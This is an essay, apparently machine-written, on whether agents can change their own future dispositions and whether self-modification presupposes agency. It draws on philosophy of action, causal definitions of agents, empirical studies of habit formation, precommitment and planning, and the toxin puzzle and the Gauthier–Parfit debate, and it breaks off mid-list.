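# Can agents modify their own future dispositions, and does self-modification presuppose agency?

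## Dispositions, agency and self-modification

Self-modification occurs when a system's own activity changes its later dispositions, deliberately or not. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a short temper, a fear of dogs or a habit of drinking in the evening. People often try to change their own dispositions. Philosophers have asked how far they can succeed, and whether the ability to do so is part of what makes someone an agent. The second question is awkward because changing oneself on purpose already seems to require an agent.

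Suppose a woman who drinks more than she would like pours her last bottle of whisky down the sink on Monday night so that she will not drink on Tuesday. If the plan works, she has changed what she will do by removing an option, but she has not obviously changed her disposition to drink. If someone put a bottle in front of her on Tuesday, she would drink from it, just as she would have on Monday.

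Suppose a drinker keeps whisky in the house and practises refusing it for three months, until the sight of it no longer tempts her. She has got rid of that disposition herself. An illness that left her unable to stand the smell of alcohol would have had the same result, but the illness would have changed her, and she would have done nothing. Another drinker has a glass every night without thinking about it, and after a year the habit has hardened. Her own activity produced that change, so it counts as self-modification even though she never aimed at it.

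A self-directed action is an intentional action whose object is oneself, such as acting to change one's own habits. Some self-directed actions, like the three months of practice, are also self-modification. Others are not, such as emptying the bottle, which is directed at the drinker's own conduct on Tuesday but changes nothing in her. Self-modification can also happen without self-directed action, as when the nightly glass changes her although she isn't drinking it to change herself.

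### What it takes to have a disposition

All this assumes that a person who pours away their whisky still has the disposition to drink. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) supports this assumption. On that analysis, a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. Let C be having whisky within reach on a free evening, and let M be drinking it. Pouring the whisky away makes C false on Tuesday, but it is still true that the person would drink the whisky if C were the case.

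A fragile glass inside a padded box is a problem for the analysis. The glass will not break if someone strikes the box, yet most people would still call it fragile. The padding masks the disposition without removing it. The drinker's husband might act like the padding by taking the drink out of her hand every time. This raises the question of whether she has lost the disposition to drink or he only masks it.

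Philosophers disagree about whether the padded glass is still disposed to break when struck. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that it has lost that disposition and has only the disposition to break when struck without padding. David Lewis tied a thing's dispositions to its intrinsic properties, which are the properties it has regardless of its surroundings. On his account, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause it to do M. Padding is a problem for this formula too, so Lewis included the absence of padding in C.

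Whatever the right view of glass, Lewis's emphasis on intrinsic properties suits self-modification better. If a person's surroundings could determine which dispositions she has, she could change herself by hiring a minder, and there would be little difference between removing an option and changing a disposition.

### Action as intentional action

Most philosophers of action start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). On this conception, intentional action is more basic than action, so we explain what an action is in terms of intentional action. Acting intentionally is also closely tied to acting for a reason.

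The standard example is a person who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. She meant to turn on the light but didn't know about the burglar. Alerting him is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Alvin Goldman preferred to say that the intentional action generates the unintentional one. His version fits the nightly drinker well. She pours each drink intentionally, and those actions generate a stronger habit, so strengthening the habit is something she does, though not intentionally.

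An agent, on this conception, is a being that can act intentionally. The standard *theory* of action adds that an action is intentional when the right mental states (a desire and a belief, or an intention) cause it in the right way. The last condition is needed because an intention can also cause a movement by accident. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to let go of the rope that holds another man, and whose intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. He does not let go on purpose, even though his intention caused the movement. The same thing can happen when people try to change themselves. A drinker could resolve to cure herself and worry about it so much that she falls ill, and the illness could take away her taste for alcohol. The cure would then result from her resolution without being something she did intentionally.

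### Agency with and without deliberation

The standard conception of agency fits adult humans and very little else. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. These forms are called minimal agency, which is goal-directed activity by a whole system and does not require deliberation.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the most detailed account of agency and sets three conditions for it. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary. It must be the source of its activity. And it must regulate that activity by a norm of its own, against which it can succeed or fail. Parkinson's tremors meet the first two conditions but fail the third. A kitten warmed by its mother fails the second, because the warmth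 serves the kitten's needs but the mother provides it. A patient undergoing surgery and a drinker whom an illness cures of drinking also fail the second condition, because neither is the source of the change.

Being the source of an activity turns out to be hard to define. It cannot mean supplying the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still doing something. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on control over the terms of the interaction, which they write as three equations:

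- dS/dt = F(S, E), given conditions Q
- dE/dt = G(S, E), given conditions Q
- Δp = H(S), over an interval T, where p is part of Q

The first two lines treat the agent's state, S, and the environment's state, E, alike. The third makes the relation asymmetric, because the agent's state alters some of the conditions, Q, under which the two interact. A cliff diver falls just as a dropped stone does, but her own muscle movements put her in the air. Q includes conditions internal to the system, so a system that altered one of these would change how it responds from then on. This account of minimal agency therefore allows self-modification without requiring it, though it does require self-maintenance, which is closer to staying the same.

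Deliberative agency is the capacity to act for reasons one has weighed. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) distinguishes it from whatever is agent-like about thermostats and cells, and notes that naturalistic accounts of free will and moral responsibility typically take it for granted. The woman at the sink has this capacity, since she has compared what Tuesday would be like with whisky and without it.

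### A causal definition

In computer science, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each history of observations. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water as effectively as a plumber could, but it is not an agent because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent if it would set a different price when its customers were more sensitive to price.

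"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns of this change and switches to the left has adapted its policy to the new consequences of its actions.

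To turn this into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues distinguish what happens on one occasion (the mouse's choice, its position, the cheese) from the mechanisms behind those events (the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, the usual place of the cheese). The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the decision rule changes. The experimenter then repeats the test with the choice cut off from its effects, for instance by putting the mouse in the same place whatever it chooses. If the decision rule no longer responds to the changed mechanism, it had been responding because of the choice's effects, and the choice counts as a decision. Cutting off the effects of later events separates goals from means. The mouse would still respond to the usual place of the cheese if eating it had no further effects, but it would ignore the ice if its position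 didn't affect whether it got the cheese. The proof that this procedure identifies the right decisions and goals assumes that agents always choose optimally, so it doesn't cover most drinkers.

A decision rule is a disposition, so on this definition an agent is a system whose dispositions would change if the consequences of its actions changed. This comes close to making self-modification part of the definition of agency, but the system need not change its own dispositions. Anything may cause the change, including learning, deliberation, an engineer or natural selection.

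### A thermostat, a bacterium and a person

| | Standard conception | Minimal agency | Deliberative agency | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, if agents need real mental states | No | No | Not alone; yes together with its design process |
| Bacterium | No, if agents need real mental states | Yes, when it steers toward food | No | Depends on the timescale |
| Person | Yes | Yes, though not in a tremor | Yes | Yes, in most of what she does |

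The first column includes the qualification because Daniel Dennett thinks it appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. On his view, there is no obvious reason not to ascribe them to a thermostat.

The thermostat does worse under other definitions of agency. Its target temperature comes from whoever set the dial, so it has no norm of its own. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that it is an agent, because it compares the room with a set point without appraising what matters. The thermostat alone doesn't meet the causal definition either. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled, the installed thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an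 agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on their definition, likewise finds that the thermostat has no model of outcomes except the one implicit in its design.

Barandiaran and colleagues treat a bacterium as a clear case of an agent when it swims toward food in a way that depends on its own metabolism. The causal definition is less clear about this case. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, include bacteria among agents, but they treat agency as a matter of degree and allow adaptation to happen over evolutionary time as well as within a life. If a cell stopped swimming toward a chemical because the chemical no longer fed it, the cell itself would have adapted. If the cell's response were fixed, only its lineage could adapt, and the cell would be like the thermostat, with natural selection in place of the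 designer.

People pass this test easily, since telling them that the consequences of an action have changed is usually enough to change what they do. But a person may not pass it in everything she does. The woman who pours her whisky down the sink would presumably have kept it if she had known that an all-night off-licence was opening downstairs, so her pouring it away depends on what it achieves. But she might drink no matter what drinking did to her, and in that respect she would be closer to the thermostat.

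Kenton and colleagues concede that their verdicts about agency depend on which variables the modeller includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that essentially the same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on whether it is drawn with mechanism variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that every condition on agency depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame, including where the system ends, what counts as the source of its action, which goals are meaningful and which changes of behaviour count as adapting. The last choice matters for dispositions because one could describe a woman who takes an umbrella on wet days either as changing her policy every morning or as keeping to a single policy of heeding the forecast.

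Barandiaran and colleagues would dispute at least the first item on that list, because they think an organism draws its own boundary by continually rebuilding itself. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Their argument most weakens judgments about agency that were already uncertain. The woman at the sink is a clearer case, because she would fail to count as an agent under few of the frames that anyone would seriously use.

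### Two questions and three senses of "presuppose"

Even if agents can change their later dispositions on purpose, that capacity may not be what makes them agents. People can also whistle on purpose, but that ability doesn't make them agents. Self-change is a better candidate, though. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives and wanting to be moved by some desires and not others. MacDermott and colleagues remark that some people see preferences about one's own agency as a hallmark of agency.

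Does self-modification presuppose agency, then? The word has at least three senses, and the answer may differ between them.

Self-modification may presuppose agency in the sense that agency has to come first. Children grab, refuse and run away for years before any of them tries to change a habit.

One thing may presuppose another causally or by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about autonomy: dealings with other people may be causally necessary for becoming autonomous, or they may be part of what being autonomous consists in. Self-directed action presupposes agency by definition, at least on the standard conception, because it is a kind of intentional action. Self-modification does not, since its definition requires only activity. For example, a cell that divides may alter the dispositions of the cells it produces without intending anything.

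One thing may also presuppose another in the sense that nobody could explain the first without relying on the second. For example, Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that a system is an individual because an observer says it is. The observer is also an agent, so it would need another observer, and so on without end. Galen Strawson's argument about choosing one's own character involves a similar regress.

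The circularity objection, a version of which the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi has defended, moves from the definition of self-directed action to a conclusion about explanation:

1. Self-directed action is intentional action whose object is oneself.
2. To perform an intentional action is already to exercise agency.
3. Nothing that is already an exercise of agency can explain what makes something an agent.

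Therefore self-directed action cannot explain what makes something an agent.

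## How people change their own dispositions, and how far they succeed

People can change an attitude by reconsidering what it is about, or by doing something to themselves that will alter it. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, calls these evaluative control and managerial control. Most self-change methods that psychologists have tested are managerial, because habits and cravings respond poorly to argument.

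### Managerial and evaluative control

Suppose a woman believes that the drive to the airport will take forty-five minutes. She then learns that she has to leave at rush hour and concludes that it will take longer. In reaching that conclusion, she has already changed her belief. This is evaluative control, which means changing an attitude by settling the question it answers. Changing one's shoes is different, because after deciding to change them, one still has to do it.

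Managerial control means changing an attitude by acting on oneself as one would act on any object. Hieronymi describes someone who cannot sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home through a storm. She phones them because believing they were safe would let her sleep. Her wish to sleep is a good reason to phone but not evidence that they are safe. If they answer, what she hears gives her the belief she wanted, but if nobody picks up, she will probably sleep even worse.

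Some emotions respond to both kinds of control. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Hieronymi points out that people revise their resentment when they learn that an injury was an accident, much as they revise a belief. They can also try to get rid of resentment as they would a headache, and a pill that removed it would work without changing their minds about the wrong.

A woman who has a habit of drinking a glass of whisky every night learns that the alcohol wakes her at four in the morning, and she decides to stop. Her belief and her intention have both changed through evaluative control, since a belief is her answer to a question about what is true and an intention is her answer to a question about what to do. But the habit is not her answer to any question, and at nine o'clock she still finds herself reaching for the bottle. To change the habit she has to manage it, for instance by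 spending her evenings somewhere else or by practising refusal.

Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, measured how far new intentions carry over into conduct. They pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. The average effect was d = 0.66 on intentions but only d = 0.36 on behaviour. (The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.36 puts the average member of the treated group ahead of about 64% of the untreated group.)

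Some philosophers doubt that evaluative control is really control. Schmitt (2011), in *Mental Agency and Attributionist (or “Real Self”) Accounts of Moral Responsibility*, argues that Hieronymi treats working out what is true as too much like deciding what to do. Without that parallel, Schmitt sees little reason to posit a special kind of agency that is neither voluntary nor passive. Her objection is plausible in simple cases, since a man who hears the front door and believes that someone is home has not obviously controlled anything. Hieronymi grants that evaluative control is strange, because people can exercise it without intending to or even noticing. But whether or not it is control, evidence can change a belief directly in a way that a reward cannot.

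### Why a belief cannot be chosen for its benefits

Bernard Williams argues in *Problems of the Self* that nobody could believe something at will, because beliefs aim at truth. People may be unable to blush at will too, he says, but only because of how they happen to be built, and one can imagine someone who blushes at will as easily as others hold their breath.

Williams doubts that anyone could acquire beliefs at will. A person with this power would know that he could use it to acquire a belief whether or not it was true. But to believe something is to take it to be true, so he could not regard a state as one of his beliefs while knowing that he had produced it without regard to its truth. He could therefore never know, of any belief he had, that he had acquired it at will. Yet he would surely have to know that he had the power, and Williams doubts that he could know this if, every time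 he used it, he had to think that he hadn't used it.

Jonathan Bennett answered Williams with an imaginary community, the Credamites. Now and then a Credamite wills himself to believe something because the belief would be good to have, and he immediately forgets that he did so. He knows that he sometimes does this, but he can never say of a current belief that he got it that way. Hieronymi accepts that the example defeats Williams's argument as he stated it, but she thinks his conclusion is right and defends it by looking at what reasons are reasons for.

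Suppose a woman will die unless she can testify convincingly that the butler is innocent. She thinks he is guilty, and she is a terrible liar. The threat to her life convinces her that it would be good to believe in his innocence, but she still thinks he did it. On Hieronymi's account, a reason always bears on some question, and the question determines which attitude changes when the reason convinces someone. The danger bears on whether the belief would be useful, not on whether the butler is guilty. To acquire the belief because it is useful, the woman has to do something to herself, and the same is true of the Credamites, who do it very fast. Their speed doesn't make believing more voluntary, just as someone who could produce dinner by deciding to would cook more easily than other people but no more voluntarily. Hieronymi holds that intentions are subject to the same limit, which is one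 source of the difficulty in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where a person stands to gain from an intention whether or not he carries it out.

People seem readier to recognise this limit in themselves than in others. Across seven studies, Cusimano and Goodwin (2020), in *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs*, found that participants thought other people could change their beliefs voluntarily more easily than they themselves could. Participants thought this of both strangers and people close to them, whether or not those people agreed with them. The studies measured opinions about control, so they cannot settle who has it, but if Williams and Hieronymi are right, participants judged themselves more accurately than they judged others.

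The arguments against believing at will do not rule out indirect methods. Williams imagines a father whose son has almost certainly drowned, and who could pay a hypnotist to make him believe that the boy is alive. If the father wants this belief only because he wants his son to be alive, hypnosis is pointless, since it will not bring the boy back. If he instead wants relief from his misery, whatever the truth, the plan is coherent, though Williams calls it deeply irrational. The hypnotist would also have to remove every other belief that implies the son's death, until the father had lost touch with a good part of reality.

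Blaise Pascal, in *Pensées*, recommends a slower method. He argues that reason cannot settle whether God exists, so people should bet on the side with the better prospects. Any finite chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite stake. Pascal's imagined opponent accepts the argument but is so made that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to act as if he believed, as other converts did, by taking holy water and having masses said, instead of looking for more proofs. Pascal says this will weaken the passions that stand in his way, and belief will follow.

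Pascal's advice works around the problem because going to mass is an action, and people can act for a reward. The wager gives the man a reason to go, and going is supposed to change him over the following months, without hypnosis or forgetting. But Pascal admits that the routine will also deaden the man's acuteness. The man says he fears exactly this, and Pascal asks what he has to lose. One answer is that he may lose the ability to tell whether his belief is well grounded. If attending mass produces faith, it presumably does so whether or not God exists. A convert who noticed this could keep his faith without embarrassment only if he thought his passions had earlier hidden the evidence from him.

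People can also manage their beliefs in order to follow the evidence. In *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, Gertler describes Diane, who has concluded from philosophical arguments that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Yet she scratches an oil executive's car with her keys and thinks he had it coming. Embarrassed by the mismatch, she takes up mindfulness meditation and eventually stops feeling indignant and blaming people. Meditation gave her no new arguments, but it helped her bring her reactions into line with the ones she already accepted. The father, by contrast, would use hypnosis to believe something against his evidence.

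Philosophers such as Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle hold that attitudes are fully a person's own when they respond directly to her reasons, and that acting on oneself to change them is a lesser kind of control. Gertler grants that responding directly to reasons is faster and more reliable, but denies that it makes the resulting attitude any more the person's own or makes her any more responsible for it. This seems right about someone who has struggled for months to live by what she thinks is true. It would be odd to say that her calm is less her own than that of someone who never had a temper.

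### Habituation

Aristotle gives the classic account of change through practice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A stone thrown upward ten thousand times will never acquire a habit of rising, but people become builders by building and just by doing just things. In Book II he considers an obvious objection, that a person who does just things must be just already. He replies that a learner can do what a just person would do without doing it as a just person does, which takes knowledge, a choice of the act for its own sake and a settled character. (Agnes Callard's work on how people come to hold new values starts from a similar difficulty.)

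Practice of this kind changes a person's disposition without changing her options. Aristotle counts someone who abstains from bodily pleasures as temperate if she is glad to abstain, but not if she resents it. By this standard, a drinker who keeps whisky in the house has succeeded when refusing it no longer bothers her, which may be weeks after she began refusing it every night.

Aristotle is less hopeful about undoing a character once it has formed. In Book III, chapter 5, he compares an unjust man to someone who has made himself ill by ignoring his doctors. Each could have avoided his condition at the start, but wishing will not make him just or healthy now, any more than it will bring back a stone he has thrown. Aristotle still holds such people responsible, because anyone but a fool knows that repeated actions produce a lasting state. Much of what he calls habituation is also something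 other people do to a child, since he gives parents and lawmakers a large part in forming good habits.

In *How Are Habits Formed*, Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how long a behaviour takes to become automatic. They asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do in the same situation, such as after breakfast, every day for twelve weeks. Each day the volunteers reported whether they had done it and how automatic it felt. For most of those with enough data, automaticity rose quickly, then levelled off. Among the 39 people whose scores fitted this curve well, the median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. Missing a single day made little difference.

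The evidence for the 66-day figure is weaker than its fame suggests, because it comes from the self-reports of well under half of the volunteers. The study lasted only 84 days, so the longest times for habit formation are projections from the curve. Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023), in *What Can Machine Learning Teach Us about Habit Formation?*, avoided self-report by using electronic records of more than 30,000 gym members and more than 3,000 hospital workers. They treated a habit as formed once a person's circumstances predicted the behaviour about as well as they ever would. Handwashing in hospitals typically took weeks to become a habit, and going to the gym took months. Neither study supports a single number for all habits.

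The people in both studies were also acquiring a habit, which may be easier than losing one. Mark Bouton (2004), in *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, reviewed experiments in which animals learned to respond to a signal and then stopped once it no longer brought food or shock. The response often returned when the experimenters moved the animals to a different setting, so the original learning had survived. If human cravings work in the same way, three months of practice at home may only mask the drinker's old disposition, and her craving may return in a new setting such as a hotel bar.

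### Precommitment

Jon Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, took his model of self-control from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He still struggles to get free when the singing starts, because the rope removes an option without changing his disposition. Elster defines binding oneself, roughly, as making a decision now that sets off a causal process in the outside world, in order to make a later decision more likely. Pouring the whisky down the sink qualifies, but a firm resolution does not, because it changes nothing outside the person who makes it.

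In *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management* (1978), Thomas Schelling studied such tactics as a contest between a person's earlier and later selves. Many of these tactics leave the tempting option open but add a penalty for choosing it. Schelling later described a Denver clinic where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor, for example, might address his letter to the board that licensed him. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter. The doctor could still take the drug, but he would probably lose his career. Like Ulysses, he needed other people to hold him to the plan after he changed his mind.

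Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested whether putting their own money at stake helped smokers quit. The study involved about 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered a randomly chosen group a six-month savings account. Those who signed up deposited their own money and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned the money, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. But the group offered the account, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it raised the pass rate among those who signed up by roughly 30 points.

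The researchers also gave a surprise test at twelve months, and the difference was still there. By then the bank had settled the accounts, so the threat of losing the deposit cannot explain why people were still abstaining. The most likely explanation is that six months without cigarettes had weakened the craving. If so, the deposit worked much as Pascal's masses were meant to, by keeping people behaving a certain way until they changed.

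The main weakness of deposit contracts is that few people want them. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), Scott Halpern and colleagues assigned 2,538 people in the United States to usual care, to programmes that paid them for quitting, or to programmes that also required a deposit of their own money. Of the people assigned to each type of programme, 90% accepted the rewards but only 13.7% accepted the deposits. After six months, 15.7% of the reward groups had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of the deposit groups and 6.0% of those with usual care. But among people who would have accepted either programme, the researchers estimated that the abstinence rate was about 13 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards. Precommitment seems to work well for the minority willing to accept it.

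### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed an easier method that removes no options. A woman who wants to drink less alcohol decides that if she is in the kitchen at nine o'clock, she will put the kettle on, instead of making a general resolution to cut down. Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that it links a situation to a response so strongly that encountering the situation is enough to start the action.

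The whisky is still in the cupboard, and she may like it as much as ever, but her plan has changed how she responds to a cue that was already there. This is a new disposition, though a very narrow one, and she acquired it in an unusual way. She exercised evaluative control over an intention by settling a question about what to do, and the near-automatic response came with it.

In an early experiment, described in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve and send it in within two days. About three-quarters of those who first specified when and where they would write it did so, compared with about a third of the others. Gollwitzer and Oettingen report that a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 such studies, with more than 8,000 participants, found an average effect of d = 0.65.

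*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), the largest recent review, covers 642 tests. Plans helped with thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour, with effects between d = 0.27 and d = 0.66. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan would do better than 61% to 75% of people without one. The effects were larger when the plan had an if-then form, when people rehearsed it and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal. This last result suggests that plans mostly help people do what they already want to do, so a drinker who was only half inclined to stop would benefit less.

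Gollwitzer co-wrote both reviews, so field trials by other researchers are a useful check. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, studied employees who received a letter about free flu shots at work. Some of the letters invited them to write down the date and time at which they would go. About 33% of the control group got vaccinated, and the invitation raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points. That is a worthwhile gain for such an inexpensive change, but much smaller than the gap in the Christmas experiment.

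A single appointment is also easier to keep than a routine. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked some of 877 gym members to choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks. The others only recorded when they had exercised over the previous two weeks. The planners took the task seriously, and most participants thought that planning helps, but the plans did not increase attendance. These were schedules and not full if-then plans, so the result does not refute Gollwitzer's method. It shows that naming a time and place is not always enough to change something people have to do repeatedly.

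Even programmes that change people's behaviour often lose their effect when they end. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman et al., 2021) compared 54 four-week programmes among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The programmes combined plans with reminders, small payments and other encouragements. About 45% of them increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%, but only 8% still had a measurable effect after the four weeks. Evidence suggests that gym habits form slowly, so four weeks was probably too short for most people to acquire one.

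### Changing a personality trait

A personality trait such as conscientiousness is broader than a habit, because it covers many tendencies to act and feel across many situations. Mirjam Stieger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,523 adults who wanted to change one of their traits (*Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, 2021). Most hoped to become less anxious and moody, more conscientious or more outgoing. For three months they received coaching through a smartphone app, which included small tasks, reminders and feedback. A control group waited a month before starting.

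Participants who used the app reported more change than those on the waiting list. Over the three months, people who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of d = 0.52, and people who wanted less of one reported a decrease of d = 0.58. Because participants had a motive to see results after three months of effort, the researchers also asked their friends, relatives and partners. These observers noticed the increases but rated them smaller (d = 0.35). The decreases they reported (d = 0.22) were not statistically significant. Friends may notice someone becoming more outgoing more easily than they notice her worrying less, or the participants may have overestimated how much calmer they were.

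The changes were still there three months after the app stopped coaching, a better result than most of the gym programmes had. But the waiting list lasted only a month, so the rest of the trial and the follow-up had no untreated comparison group. Some of the later change might have happened anyway, particularly if people signed up at a low point. Participants also had daily outside help, so the trial cannot show how far they would have got by themselves.

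In *You Have to Follow Through*, Nathan Hudson and colleagues (2019) studied 377 students over fifteen weeks. Each week the students could take on challenges, such as starting a conversation with a stranger, designed to move a trait in the direction they had chosen. The more challenges they completed, the more their self-reported traits changed. Students who accepted challenges but did not complete them made no progress, and in some cases their traits moved the other way.

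## Choosing to have a disposition one will later have reason to break

A drinker who practises refusing whisky wants her new disposition because of what it will make her do. Other dispositions are worth having because of how people respond to them. Lenders trust a man who always keeps his word, and a country that is sure to retaliate may never face an attack. A person can gain from having such a disposition and still lose by acting on it. This raises the questions of whether she can acquire the disposition simply by deciding to, and whether it would be rational to act on it once she had it.

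### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, whose accuracy she doesn't doubt, will check whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind afterwards.

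| | Drinks in the afternoon | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink at midnight | $1,000,000 and a day of illness | $1,000,000 |
| Does not intend to drink | A day of illness | Nothing |

She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But in both rows she does better by not drinking, and by the afternoon she can no longer affect which row she is in.

Her first idea is to intend to drink and then change her mind in the morning. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. She could give herself a reason to drink, for example by signing an agreement to donate everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, and it also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Just before midnight she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin. If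 an intention were a command to oneself, this would work. Kavka thinks that an intention is instead a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, and his argument can be set out in steps:

1. An intention to drink has to be based on reasons for drinking.
2. A reason for drinking is something the woman values about drinking or about its consequences.
3. The money arrives, or fails to arrive, hours before she would drink, so it is not a consequence of drinking.
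4. The money is therefore a reason to have the intention, but not a reason to drink.
5. She knows this, so she cannot base an intention to drink on the money.

The butler case had the same structure, with a belief in place of the intention.

Kavka says that the agent cannot form the intention to drink the toxin, or would at least find it extremely difficult. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes the claim that she cannot have the intention at all from the weaker claim that she cannot form it rationally. If only the weaker claim is true, hypnosis could still produce the intention. Kavka also allows an exception for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could promise herself to drink, and she would then have a reason to drink in the afternoon, because drinking would keep her promise. So what someone can intend depends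 partly on what she already cares about.

### Gauthier on dispositions that pay

David Gauthier rejects the assumption that a person who wants her life to go well should choose among possible actions by how each would affect the rest of her life, though he calls it natural in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). On that assumption, nobody has a reason to drink the toxin. His best-known argument against it, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), concerns promises.

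Suppose two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. Each can save the other three days of work by spending one day helping, so if both help, each gains two days. But once the first farmer's crop is in, he would do better not to return the favour. If he always does what he expects to be best for him, and his neighbour can tell, she won't help with his crop. Gauthier calls such a person a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements like this one with people who are disposed to keep them too, so he gains the two days that the straightforward maximizer misses.

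Gauthier concludes that people should judge dispositions by their benefits and judge actions by the dispositions they come from. Being trustworthy is rational because trustworthy people do better, so returning the favour is rational for the farmer, even though it takes him a day and gains him nothing further.

The farmer would do better still if he only seemed trustworthy, since he would then gain three days. Gauthier answers that people are "translucent", meaning that they cannot always hide their intentions. If the neighbour sees through a false promise with probability *p*, and always recognises a sincere one, a deceiver can expect to gain 3(1 − *p*) days. This is less than two days whenever *p* is greater than one third. Gauthier's argument therefore requires people to be fairly good at spotting liars, but not perfect.

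### Parfit's objection

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) agrees that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like trustworthiness, but denies that this makes it rational to act on that disposition. His main counterexample adapts an idea of Thomas Schelling's. A robber threatens to start shooting a man's children unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. Giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, then tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee.

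It was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to take an antidote while the robber was still in the house. Yet what he does under the drug's influence is plainly irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour is rational on any view because it convinces the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. While the robber is deciding to leave, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing, but it results from a disposition that was worth having, so Gauthier has to call it rational. This is hard to accept because the man is not even trying to get what he wants.

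Another of Parfit's examples puts pressure on how Gauthier's view should be stated. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One of them keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to make the other his slave. The second person protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then the first person, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Should the threat-ignorer refuse? Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view:

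- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that it would make one's life go better.
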